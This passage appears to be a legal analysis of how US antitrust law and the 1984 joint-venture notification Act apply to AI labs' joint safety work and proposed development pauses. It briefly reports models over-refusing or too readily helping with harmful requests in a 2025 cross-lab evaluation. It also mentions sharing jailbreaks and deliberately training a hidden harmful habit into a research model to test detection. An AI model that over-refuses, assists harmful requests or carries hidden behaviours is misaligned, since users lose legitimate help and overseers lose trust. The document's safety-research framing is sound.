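| March 2026 | 5 | 13 | 2 |

Most new members are now individuals, from places as far apart as Toronto, Seoul and Bhopal. The January 2026 update added Amazon and reported the departure of Alibaba, a founding member, and of the AI chip companies SambaNova and Tenstorrent.

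MLCommons lists these individuals as parties to the venture, just as it lists NVIDIA. This is cautious, but it creates a clerical risk. One undisclosed new member can remove the limit on damages for every party, so an administrator who overlooks a volunteer's form could leave Google and Microsoft without that protection. A frontier safety venture with six corporate members would have far less paperwork, and so less risk of such a mistake.

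Companies also need to be careful about which of their legal entities they name. The 2020 notice lists "Arm Limited & Its Subsidiaries" but lists Google LLC without its subsidiaries, and the 2026 notice names Amazon.com Services LLC. If a different company in the same group employs the staff who do the work, a plaintiff might claim that their employer was never disclosed. Companies can avoid this by listing every entity whose staff will take part.

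### What MLCommons gains from filing

By filing, MLCommons mainly limits what its members would owe if they lost a lawsuit.

Suppose a start-up designs an unusual AI chip, and the larger chipmakers in the consortium choose a test on which it performs badly. Customers see the low score and buy elsewhere. The start-up sues, proves that the others chose the test to hurt it, and wins $40 million in lost profits. The members owe $40 million plus interest if the consortium filed its notification, and $120 million if it did not. In the second case, the start-up can collect the whole sum from whichever member is richest. A company such as Google or NVIDIA therefore has a reason to care whether a consortium files, even if it may have played only a small part in it.

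The start-up would argue that the limit on damages does not apply, because MLCommons notified the agencies of research, not of rigging a test. The table-saw makers would have faced a similar argument if SawStop had sued in time. MLCommons would have the better case, because choosing tests is central to the work it disclosed, and a venture would hardly need the limit if the limit covered only blameless conduct. If the members had also agreed not to buy the start-up's chips, they would probably lose the limit and the guarantee of the rule of reason for that agreement.

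MLCommons could perhaps have filed as a standards development organization, if its procedures met the five tests that Congress set in 2004, but the protection would not have covered its member companies, which have the most to lose. Standards bodies and research ventures also disclose different information in their filings. The National Fire Protection Association, a standards body whose members took part in the *Allied Tube* vote, updated its list of standards and committee activities in July 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *MLCommons Adds Worldwide Tech Pals, Bids Some Farewell* (2026). MLCommons reports its members, because as parties to a joint venture they share its protection.

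### Why groups with public output file

Open-source foundations file notifications even though they give their work away. A competitor can download Node.js or Rust as easily as a member can. In their notices, the foundations give only the limit on damages as the purpose of filing, in almost identical wording from one group to the next.

Publishing the results removes one of the harms that Congress identified in 1984, that a venture might shut out rivals who need its results, but it does not prevent disputes about what happens before publication. The sponsors of the Open Software Foundation intended to license their operating system widely, and Addamax still sued them for choosing another company's security software. A modern foundation makes similar choices when it decides which company's code to include or which technical direction a project should take. The losing company can read the finished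 code, but it still loses the customers it expected to win.

The members also compete in the products they build with the shared code. Amazon competes with Google and Microsoft in cloud computing, and engineers who plan a common project may learn about the other companies' commercial plans. If a customer later accuses the members of fixing prices, it may add the joint project to its complaint, and the limit on damages would reduce the value of that part of the claim.

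Filing takes little work compared with these risks, since after the first letter a group mostly has to keep its list of members up to date. It also reveals little about an open-source foundation, whose members are usually public already because foundations advertise their sponsors, while two drug companies working on a secret project would have more to disclose. Large companies' lawyers may also be more willing to approve membership in a group that has already filed, since MCC's founders found that companies hesitated to join while they feared liability.

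None of this shows that the foundations needed protection, and lawsuits against notified ventures are rare. Many groups probably file as a routine precaution.

### Keeping new work within an old notification

TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, filed its original notification on 21 October 1988. In August 2022 the Department of Justice published an update listing more than 30 new members, from countries including Finland and Botswana, and the association filed another update in 2026. Reporting new members is routine for such a group, but keeping its activities within the scope of the original notification takes more judgment, because a group's work changes over decades.

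MLCommons is a useful example because it added safety tests after it filed. In at least one notice in each year from 2021 to 2026, the DOJ recorded that MLCommons had reported no change in its planned activity. If MLCommons never filed a separate notification for AILuminate, the group's chatbot safety test, its lawyers presumably thought the test was part of the "measurement and validation of machine learning". That reading seems right, because the phrase names a subject and a kind of work without limiting the group to speed or any particular test. A notification that covered only speed tests for AI chips would have been out of date by 2024.

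A court would rely on the confidential letter, which may be more detailed than the notice. The court might also read the final item in the list, the other activities that the board may approve, less generously. That phrase is vaguer than the conference committee's example of an inadequate description, which at least mentioned research. If MLCommons began a project that only this phrase covered, its members would probably face treble damages for any loss the project caused.

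For example, the members might decide to pool reports of accidents involving AI systems that their customers use. The project could qualify because the Act allows companies to exchange research information. But collecting accident reports is not obviously measurement or validation, so a careful lawyer would disclose it. The Department of Justice's update form lets a group report a change in its membership, its "nature and objectives", or both. A consortium that already writes to the agencies every quarter can add a paragraph about the new project to its next letter.

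No letter or charter could cover an agreement among the members not to sell chatbots that score below a certain mark on AILuminate, because the Act excludes such restrictions on production and marketing. The consortium avoids this problem by publishing scores and leaving each company to decide how to respond.

MLCommons is stronger evidence that a consortium can change its members under one notification than that it can change its work. It has admitted members with hundreds of kinds of expertise and interests, from chipmakers to individual students of machine learning, but all of its known tests measure AI systems, and no plaintiff has challenged the scope of its filing.

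### The search for filings by frontier-lab forums

A general web search on 4 December 2026 for the Frontier Model Forum and the name of the Act found no notice. A second search, for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups, also found none. Neither search used the Federal Register's own search tool, so they could have missed a notice. General searches do find the notices of MLCommons and the software foundations, which appear on several legal websites, so an overlooked notice is somewhat less likely. If a group withdrew its filing before publication, there would be no notice, but the filing would not protect the group either.

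The Frontier Model Forum's stated aims overlap with the Act's purposes. *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* gives the Forum's core mandates as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing science and independent research, and facilitating information sharing. The Act lists both joint research and the exchange of research information.

If the Forum decided against filing, it has not publicly explained why. Hiding its membership is an unlikely reason, because it publishes its members' names. Its lawyers may have thought that safety research was unlikely to cause anyone a loss, or that the Forum mostly supports work that others do. They may also not have considered the Act.

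The Forum's founders announced it in July 2023, so it is probably too late to notify their founding agreement. The members could still sign and notify a new agreement for a specific project, such as a shared set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong or have belonged to a notified consortium that tests AI systems, so they would be familiar with the procedure.

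## Whether joint safety work by frontier AI labs would qualify

Most of the safety work that frontier labs do together, or might soon do, fits one of the purposes Congress listed in the Act. The work stops qualifying when the labs make promises to each other about their own products or customers. Pooling data on customers who copy models and building a model together are harder to classify.

### What the labs already do together

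In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested four OpenAI models through OpenAI's developer API, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's. Each lab relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. Anthropic did not see the private reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. The labs exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

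Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too readily helped simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in tests for invented facts. Both labs warned against exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models better.

The exercise carried little antitrust risk. Apart from the relaxed filters, each lab saw roughly what a paying customer sees, and neither accepted limits on what it could sell. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5 in early August, between the tests and the publication of the results. Customers also learned something about the quality of both companies' products, which a court can count as a benefit to competition.

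The members of the Frontier Model Forum have gone further on paper. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes an agreement that every member had signed. Experts and lawyers from the member companies had spent about a year settling its scope. It lets members share three kinds of information with each other:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards);
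- threats, meaning attempts to break into or tamper with models, including who is behind them and what methods they use;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to prepare test data for prompts that can have either a harmless or a dangerous purpose. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

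The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that became public in September 2026 are the newest and least documented form of cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, the talks are apparently about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. That may be why OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

### How cautious the members are

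The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has described antitrust law as more of an obstacle. His written testimony to a congressional subcommittee presented the sharing mechanism as one of the Forum's main achievements (Meserole, 2026). But the mechanism has not led members to work together freely on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that Chinese labs were doing this on a large scale, often through deceptive accounts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article from the summer of 2026, quotes Meserole's testimony that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

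Lehane and Meserole were probably talking about different activities. When labs test each other's models, nobody loses access to anything, but acting together against distillation may lead them to refuse the same customers, and joint refusals are much more suspect under antitrust law.

The Forum has an interest in stressing the problem. In a brief that May, it had called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). But Meserole's statement is specific, and a director gains little by telling Congress that his members have not discussed an urgent problem. The statement is the best public evidence that antitrust concerns have held back a particular piece of joint work, though it does not show that the concerns were correct.

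### Cross-testing unreleased models

If two labs repeated the 2025 exercise on unreleased models, the work would plainly be experimentation, the first of the Act's purposes. It would also fit the third, which includes the "testing of models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes". Congress was thinking of engineering models in 1984, but an unreleased AI model is a prototype in any ordinary sense. Exchanging the results would fit the Act's purpose of exchanging research information.

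The risk comes from the commercial information that access reveals. A lab that receives a model for testing in March can guess that its competitor will release it in the spring. Felstead notes that a competitor might infer market-sensitive information from a non-public model. The exclusions on price data and outside production data apply only to what the research does not reasonably require. A tester needs the model, an account of its safeguards, and perhaps the private reasoning text that Anthropic lacked in 2025, but not the price, the launch date or the names of early customers. Inferring that a model is nearly finished is probably acceptable, since any tester must learn that the model exists.

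Labs can reduce the risk by giving access only to a separate test team that reports nothing else to its own product managers. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, recommends safeguards of this kind in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), including firewalls, independent administrators and secure "clean rooms" for data.

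A contract for this work would almost certainly forbid the testers to train their own models on what they see. That restricts a member's research, but it falls within the Act's exception for preventing the misuse of confidential information. A promise to hold back a release until the partner has finished testing does not fall within that exception. It restricts how a member markets its own product, and Congress made no exception for restrictions adopted for good reasons.

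### A shared test suite

A common set of safety tests would qualify most easily. Writing tests is experimentation and the development of engineering techniques, and MLCommons has filed notifications for similar work since 2020. The labs could also show benefits. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that better common tooling and more standardization would make the next one easier, and Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore all the useful ways to test a model's behavior in difficult situations. The Frontier Model Forum's members already support such work indirectly. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) reports more than $10 million in research funding through the AI Safety Fund, some of it for new safety tests such as the Virology Capability Test.

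Joint work on safety tests might not qualify if the labs also promise to use the tests. If three labs agree that each will run the suite on every model before release, they are placing a requirement on each member's own production and marketing, as carmakers do when they agree to fit a new buckle. The labs can avoid this by writing the suite together and letting each lab announce separately whether it will use it.

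A promise by the labs to use only the shared test suite would fall under the Act's exclusion for restrictions on outside research, and it would also be hard to defend under ordinary antitrust law. If the suite missed a danger, every lab would miss it, which is the kind of industry-wide mistake that worried the 1984 conference committee.

### Incident and misuse reports

The Act allows a venture to collect, exchange and analyze "research or production information". Whether an incident report counts depends on its contents.

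Technical reports qualify most easily. If researchers at one lab discover a jailbreak that probably works on other labs' models too, their description of it is research information and is unlike the data that antitrust lawyers worry about. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes a 2014 statement by the DOJ and the FTC that information on cyber threats is typically very technical and very different from prices, output or business plans.

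A report on an accident in a product that customers use is a slightly harder case. It concerns how a member runs its own service, so it may be production information from outside the venture, which members can exchange only if their project reasonably requires it. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the other labs need to know what the agent was told to do, what it did and which safeguard failed, but not how many paying customers were affected or what compensation they received.

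Account data is the hardest. A copier can spread its requests over several labs so that its traffic looks ordinary at each of them. Meserole testified that the information needed to detect copying is scattered across many companies. Just Security cites a list of useful data from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. (Hashing turns a text into a short code, so that two labs can tell whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.)

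Two parts of the Act could cause trouble. The first is the list of purposes, because a record of who opened an account is not obviously research or production information. The labs have a good argument if the venture studies how copying campaigns work and uses the data to build better detectors, but a weaker one if they only exchange lists of suspects. The second is the exclusion for exchanging information about sales, marketing and distribution, which could easily include customer records. The labs would have to show that their research reasonably requires each item they share. Hashed prompts and network origins would probably meet that test, while a customer's spending and contract terms would not.

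How the labs use the data matters even more. The Act does not protect an agreement to close every account that one lab reports, because such an agreement restricts each lab's freedom to provide its service. A court might also treat it as a group boycott under ordinary antitrust law. Each lab can instead look at the evidence and decide what to do about its own customers.

Suppose a start-up sends thousands of automated prompts to three labs while building a legitimate product. One lab reports it as a suspected copier, all three close its accounts on the same afternoon, and the start-up loses $15 million. If the start-up proves that the labs had agreed to act on each other's reports, they owe triple damages of $45 million whether or not they filed a notification. If each lab decided for itself, the start-up can challenge only the exchange of data. If it wins that claim, a notification that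 described the exchange would limit the award to $15 million plus interest. The labs' internal records would be important because the simultaneous closures look like an agreement.

The Act does not change privacy law or the promises labs have made to their customers, so lawyers would also have to review account data for compliance with both.

### Pooled computing

The Act lets a joint venture establish and operate facilities for its work, so a cluster of computer chips that several labs share for safety research qualifies. It qualifies because of the research, since sharing computers is not itself one of the purposes the Act lists. If one lab used idle time on the cluster to train its commercial chatbot, the Act would not protect that use.

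Members would need to know what the shared chips cost, but not what each pays for its own data centers. A member that also sells computing to the public, such as Google, can tell the others what it will charge the venture, but has no reason to tell them what it charges its other customers.

The most likely mistake is in how the labs describe their contributions. A promise by each lab to give the project 5,000 chips is an ordinary contribution to a joint venture. Promising to devote a fifth of all its computing to safety, though it sounds similar and more generous, limits the share of its chips that each lab can use for its own products, so it probably falls under the exclusions on outside research and outside production.

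### A jointly built research model

Labs might also build a model together for research. For example, they could train a hidden harmful habit into it, then see whose methods detect the habit. Felstead thinks joint model development, like cross-testing and sharing incident reports, may be unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns.

Whether the work counts as research or production depends on how the labs use the finished model. If they only run experiments on it, the model fits the Act's provision for the "experimental production" of models and prototypes. If they sell access to it, they are producing a service, and the Act would not protect an agreement to sell it jointly to outsiders. The answer is less certain if each lab runs the joint model continuously to screen the prompts that customers send to its own chatbot, because the model is then part of several commercial services even though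 nobody sells it. A plaintiff would have a strong argument that the venture was engaged in production, since Congress did not limit production to goods for sale.

If jointly training a model is production, the limit on damages applies only if the venture meets the location and nationality conditions in section 4306. Its principal facilities must be in the United States. A court would probably look first to the data center where the labs train the model, since most of the money goes there. Training the model in Norway for the cheap electricity would therefore put the limit at risk. If the chips were in Texas and most of the researchers in London, a plaintiff could argue that the London laboratory was the principal facility, but the labs would have the better case.

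American labs without a controlling foreign owner meet the nationality condition. A French lab probably would too, because France has treaty commitments to American companies. A lab under Chinese control might fail it, and every member would then lose the limit on damages for the model. A foreign fund that owns shares in a lab but cannot direct its management should not affect whether the lab meets the condition.

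The exclusion for existing facilities should not be a problem, because a newly trained model is a new product even if the labs train it in an old data center.

Labs that meet both conditions can list production as a possible purpose and disclose their nationality when they file. This takes little effort and avoids a dispute later. Labs that fail either condition should keep the model in the laboratory and say so in their contract.

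The table summarizes the five activities, assuming a signed contract. Incident and misuse reports have two rows because account data raises different problems from technical and accident reports. The letters refer to the purposes in section 4301(a)(6) and the numbers to the exclusions in section 4301(b).

| Activity | Purposes that fit | Exclusions that threaten | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
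| Cross-testing unreleased models | Experiments (A), testing prototypes (C), exchanging research information (F) | Price and marketing data (1), outside production data (5), marketing restrictions (2) | Covered, if no release has to wait for the tests |
| Shared test suite | Experiments (A), engineering techniques (B), exchanging research information (F) | Marketing and production restrictions (2, 6), limits on outside research (3) | Covered, if each lab decides alone whether to use it |
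| Technical and accident reports | Exchanging research or production information (F) | Outside production data (5) | Covered |
| Account data on suspected copiers | Exchanging research information (F), arguably | Sales and distribution data (1), marketing restrictions (2) | Uncertain for the exchange; not covered for joint blocking |
| Pooled computing | The purposes of the research it serves (A, C) | Limits on outside research and production (3, 6) | Covered, for research only |
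| Joint research model | Experimental production (C), or production (D) | Marketing restrictions (2), existing facilities (7) | Covered as research; as production, damages are limited only if the labs meet section 4306 |

### The objection that research moves too fast for contracts

Felstead reads the Act as covering many forms of joint safety work, such as designing "red-teaming" procedures (simulated attacks that expose a model's weaknesses) and exchanging technical benchmarks. His two main reservations are that the Act excludes agreements to pause development and that the word "contract" in section 4302 may leave out useful work that labs do informally.

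Just Security is more pessimistic, arguing that formal contracts will often be unhelpful or inappropriate in AI research, so notification under the Act "will generally not be available". A researcher who finds a weakness in several companies' models may need to reach the other companies before attackers find it too. Antitrust analysis takes time and depends on the facts of each case, so a company's lawyers can't easily give researchers general permission to contact their counterparts at other companies. Busy researchers may decide not to ask. Start-ups with few lawyers are in a worse position than large labs.

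The article was written by people who had drafted a bill on the subject and support the one now before Congress, so they have some reason to find the existing law inadequate. But their description of researchers and lawyers is plausible, and they report hearing it often from employees of leading developers in private discussions.

Labs could sign one standing agreement, notify it once and then exchange information as often as they like, because the Act doesn't require a new contract or filing for each conversation. The Forum has already shown that the agreement part of this is possible. Its members took about a year to settle their agreement, but could then exchange jailbreaks without negotiating again.

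Filing would not slow the labs down. EVESE, a research consortium on electric vehicles, filed on 24 September 2020, and the Department of Justice published its notice three weeks later. When EVESE filed an update in 2023, the only change since December 2021 was that one member, the boat maker Brunswick, had left. The membership of a venture of three or six labs would probably be just as stable. Its researchers would not have to wait for the notice, since the limit on damages also covers earlier conduct if nobody has sued yet.

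One weakness in the reply is that the Forum describes its information sharing as voluntary. If no member has to share anything, a plaintiff could argue that a researcher who sends a jailbreak to another lab is doing a favor and not "performing a contract", so the guarantee of the rule of reason does not apply. The labs could answer that the researcher is using a channel the contract created, under rules it imposes. They could strengthen this answer by accepting a few binding duties, such as reviewing every report within a week and keeping it confidential.

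Section 4303, which limits damages, covers conduct "within the scope of a notification" filed for a joint venture and does not mention a contract. The labs need a written agreement to file, but once they have filed, the limit can cover an informal phone call on a subject the notification describes. The formal-contract objection is therefore weaker against filing, as Just Security raises it, than against the rule of reason, as Felstead raises it.

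A standing agreement also helps only those who have signed it. A student or start-up that finds a serious flaw and calls three labs is not a party. The labs could let newcomers join by signing one page and report each new member to the agencies within 90 days, but a person with one warning to pass on will not bother. In practice this gap matters little, because a single technical warning is about the least risky thing that competitors can tell each other, and it's hard to imagine who would lose money from it.

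The last difficulty is more serious because, even if a contract tells researchers which subjects are safe, someone must still judge whether a particular exchange is "reasonably required" for the venture's purpose. The labs can reduce the number of these judgments by listing in advance what researchers may send without asking a lawyer. The list would include technical flaws but exclude anything that identifies a customer. Meserole's testimony shows the limits of this method. By June 2026 the Forum's members had had a standing agreement with antitrust compliance rules for more than a year, but they still had not discussed how to counter distillation. Since they already had an agreement, the nature of the subject presumably stopped them.

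On balance, the need for a formal contract is not a good reason to reject the Act, because labs that work together repeatedly can meet its requirements with one agreement. The larger problem is that some of what the labs want to do, including joint action against copiers, would fall outside the Act however they drafted the contract.

### A three-lab agreement

Suppose three American labs sign an agreement called the Joint Safety Research Project. Its stated purpose is to study dangerous abilities and behavior in AI models and to develop ways to detect and reduce them. An annex lists the projects: cross-testing, a shared test suite, reports on flaws and incidents, and a study of the methods copiers use. The agreement names every company in each lab's corporate group whose staff will take part, and appoints an outside administrator to keep records and report new members to the agencies.

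For most subjects, the labs could choose a clause that stays within the Act or a similar one that does not.

| Subject | Clause that stays inside the Act | Clause that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Each lab gives the other labs' test teams access to the models it chooses, when it chooses | No lab releases a model until the other two have tested it for two weeks |
| Test results | Each lab receives the results and decides alone how to respond | No lab releases a model that fails the shared tests |
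| Safeguards | Any lab may adopt any safeguard at any time | No lab adopts an expensive safeguard before the others are ready |
| Confidential material | Testers may not train their own models on what they see | No lab may research certain safety methods on its own |
| Suspected copiers | The administrator matches hashed prompts and network data, and each lab decides about its own accounts | All three labs close any account that one of them reports |
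| Computing | Each lab lends 5,000 chips to the project | Each lab limits the chips it uses for its next commercial model |
| Commercial plans | Staff do not discuss prices, release dates or customers | The labs share release calendars so that launches do not collide |
| Customers | The agreement does not mention them | One lab sells to businesses and another to consumers |

The rule in the first row, which requires two weeks of testing before each release, sets a minimum delay for every product, though well-meaning lawyers could mistake it for a research rule. The labs can get most of the benefit if each announces its own early-access policy, which it could then change without asking the others.

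In 1969 the government accused the carmakers of using joint research to delay pollution controls. AI labs could likewise be tempted to delay a safeguard if it makes a model slower or more likely to refuse customers' requests. The clause on safeguards expressly allows each lab to adopt a safeguard before the others do, which protects the public and gives the labs evidence that they did not use the project to hold each other back.

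The labs could still lose under the rule of reason. Three leading developers would account for a large part of the research market, far above the 15 to 20 percent that Baxter considered harmless in 1984, so they would have to rely on the work's benefits and limited scope. Abbott thinks that the agencies should ordinarily leave AI research ventures alone if the participants "remain free to compete independently in downstream markets", which the clauses in the middle column try to ensure. According to Just Security, public safety arguments do not fare well under the rule of reason. The labs would do better to explain how the project gives customers more reliable products and saves each lab from repeating the others' experiments.

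Written clauses also count for little if the staff ignore them. If the agreement leaves every release to the individual lab, but the three research directors settle release dates over dinner, a court will look at what the directors agreed.

### Whether to file

The three labs would be guaranteed the rule of reason without notifying anyone. The limit on damages would require a public notice, so they have to decide whether it is worth giving one.

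Filing would probably save the labs only a modest amount for companies of their size. If their lawyers put the chance of losing a lawsuit over the project at 1 in 200 and the plaintiff's loss at $50 million, trebling would add $100 million, so filing would save the labs about $500,000 on average, less some interest. But a notification takes only a few days of lawyers' time and an occasional update. Filing also greatly lowers the worst-case damages, which may matter more than the average to a cautious general counsel when a company is deciding whether to take part.

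The notice would reveal the labs' names and the general area of work, which are already public for most of their joint activities. OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 results themselves, the Forum lists its members, and Lehane told reporters about the talks with Google DeepMind. The notice need not describe particular tests, and the details in the letter stay confidential. Copiers might learn that the labs are comparing data, but the Forum has already announced that its members share information about threats and the people behind them. A joint model is the one project labs might prefer to hide, because competitors could learn from the notice where the labs' research is heading.

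DOJ staff read each notification, and journalists might mistake the filing for a sign that the labs have something to fear. But a published notice can also start the four-year period for filing lawsuits, as one helped to do for the table-saw makers.

Filing would have made little sense for the 2025 exercise, which lasted a few weeks, involved only released models and plausibly harmed nobody. It makes more sense for a lasting project with regular meetings. The Forum's members can no longer file notice of their information-sharing agreement, because the 90 days ran out by 26 June 2025 at the latest. The planned extension to other companies would give them another opportunity, since a new agreement with new parties and perhaps a wider scope would look like a new venture rather than a redated version of the old one.

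Labs that want to exchange account data have the strongest reason to file, since a wrongly accused customer is the person most likely to sue them. They can also be least certain that the limit on damages would hold. If they go ahead, they should describe the exchange plainly in the confidential letter, including the kinds of data and the research they will use it for. A court would then be unlikely to find that the exchange went beyond what they had disclosed, but it might still find that the data concerned sales rather than research.

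## 2026: agreements to slow AI development and the proposals for new protection

Frontier labs can bring most of their joint safety work within the Act by drafting their agreements carefully, but a coordinated pause would fall outside it however the agreement was drafted. This limit mattered mainly to academics until 2026. That year, Anthropic's chief executive publicly proposed that labs slow down together, four subscribers sued the leading AI companies, alleging that they had agreed to do so, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would make some pauses lawful.

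### From a request for comments to a lawsuit

In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which had explained since 2000 how they judged joint work between rivals. Early in 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Just Security lists RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks among the organizations that asked for guidance on AI safety. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, the copying of models through their outputs.

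By June Anthropic had itself raised the idea of a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an essay by the company's Anthropic Institute on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It set that condition because a lab that stops alone only changes who is in the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had published a letter asking every lab to stop training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab stopped.

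In July senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced their bill with two members of the House.

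Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps, according to Holland & Knight's summary. First, labs would give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common checkpoints, under which a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to meet agreed safety conditions before its developer went further. These labs might also limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments would extend the arrangement to the rest of the world, including non-democracies.

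Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support, and he mentioned mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he thought the government did not have to join the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI could start work without first getting an antitrust exemption or a new law.

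### Why a pause falls outside the Act

Suppose three labs test their models together for skill at cyberattacks. They agree that if any model passes a certain score, all three will stop training comparable models, and none will release one until its safeguards meet an agreed standard.

The testing is joint research, and so is a joint search for better safeguards. The Act covers both. The promises to stop are another matter:

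- The promise to stop training limits each lab's own research outside the venture. Congress excluded such limits unless they prevent misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results, and the labs are trying to prevent something else.
- The promise to hold back a release restricts how each lab markets its own product. Congress excluded this without any exception for good reasons.
- If the labs also promise to withdraw a model that customers already use, they restrict outside production as well as marketing, again without an exception.

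The labs cannot protect these promises by arguing that their venture reasonably requires them, or by filing a notification. Subscribers who sued over the pause could claim treble damages, while a rival who sued over the joint testing could recover only its actual loss.

Most of Amodei's second step has the same problem. A shared cap on training compute, or on the use of AI to improve AI, limits the labs' research outside the venture. A checkpoint before further training also limits research, and a checkpoint before release limits marketing. His first step avoids the problem because a lab can admit evaluators without making an agreement with a competitor.

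Within the Act, labs could lawfully agree to stop one kind of training, the training of a model they were building jointly. But they would still have to let each member decide whether to release that model, and moving all frontier development into one joint project would remove far more competition than a pause would.

Much milder agreements also fall outside the Act. Just Security gives the example of an executive order that asks labs to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time but fear losing ground to the others. An agreement among them to allow 60 days would restrict marketing, as would an agreement to give only trusted partners early access in order to delay copying.

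### How ordinary antitrust law would judge it

Labs that agree to a pause outside the Act lose the guarantee of the rule of reason and have to argue for it, though the pause is not automatically illegal. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, and Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also make the agreement easy to prove. Labs will trust a pause only if it includes commitments, notice to the other labs, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating. A written scheme with those features is close to a complete record of an agreement to restrict output.

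If the court finds an agreement, the test it chooses may decide the case. Holland & Knight think no safety justification is likely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. They cite *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers in Washington jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the old fees were too low and that the higher ones had improved the defendants' representation, but it still held the boycott illegal per se.

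The labs' best reply would be to argue, under the ancillary restraints doctrine, that the pause is necessary for their joint testing. Suppose the testing shows that three unreleased models share a serious flaw. A lab that reveals its model's weaknesses and delays release to fix them could lose customers to a partner that takes the findings and releases first. A promise by all three to wait six weeks for the repair might then be necessary to persuade anyone to take part. The argument weakens as the pause gets longer and covers more models. It would hardly work for an open-ended stop to all frontier training, because the labs could test each other's models without one.

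Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. He does not rely on this argument. Whatever the final result, a lab's general counsel has to consider years of litigation, treble damages and state attorneys general whom federal officials cannot restrain.

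### Whether safety counts under the rule of reason

Under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the 1978 case on competitive bidding, a court may disregard a lab's main reason for pausing even if the lab persuades it to apply the rule of reason.

The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and that people could die as a result. Justice Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the rule of reason is an inquiry into a restraint's effect on competition, and that a defendant cannot win by arguing that competition is itself harmful. The Court therefore did not examine whether the society's safety argument was true, and called its defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on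 the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Stevens also wrote that exceptions for goods that can kill people, such as cars, drugs and aircraft parts, "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on benefits for college athletes, the Court again rejected the argument that restraints should be excused because they serve important social goals.

The labs could argue that safety benefits their customers. Businesses want AI agents that do not delete their files, and a court can count a better product as a benefit. But the engineers in *Professional Engineers* made almost the same argument about quality, and a customer who wants caution can already buy from the most cautious lab. The labs' stronger argument is that customer choice does not work for catastrophic risks, because most of the danger falls on people other than the customer. Economists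 would call this a market failure. Under that decision, however, the remedy has to come from Congress, not from an agreement among the sellers.

The Court told the society that it could seek permission for a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids. By analogy, labs could probably defend a common rule against misleading safety claims, because it would help customers compare products. An agreement to offer customers less, or to release products later, is much closer to the rule the Court struck down.

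Lawyers disagree about how strict the decision is. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel said that it arguably forbids weighing safety against lost competition, and that agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway. Another thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Their views may be similar in practice, since most legitimate cooperation does not reduce competition. For a true pause, the first contributor's reading seems better, although no court has applied the decision to a danger of this size.

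### The subscribers' lawsuit

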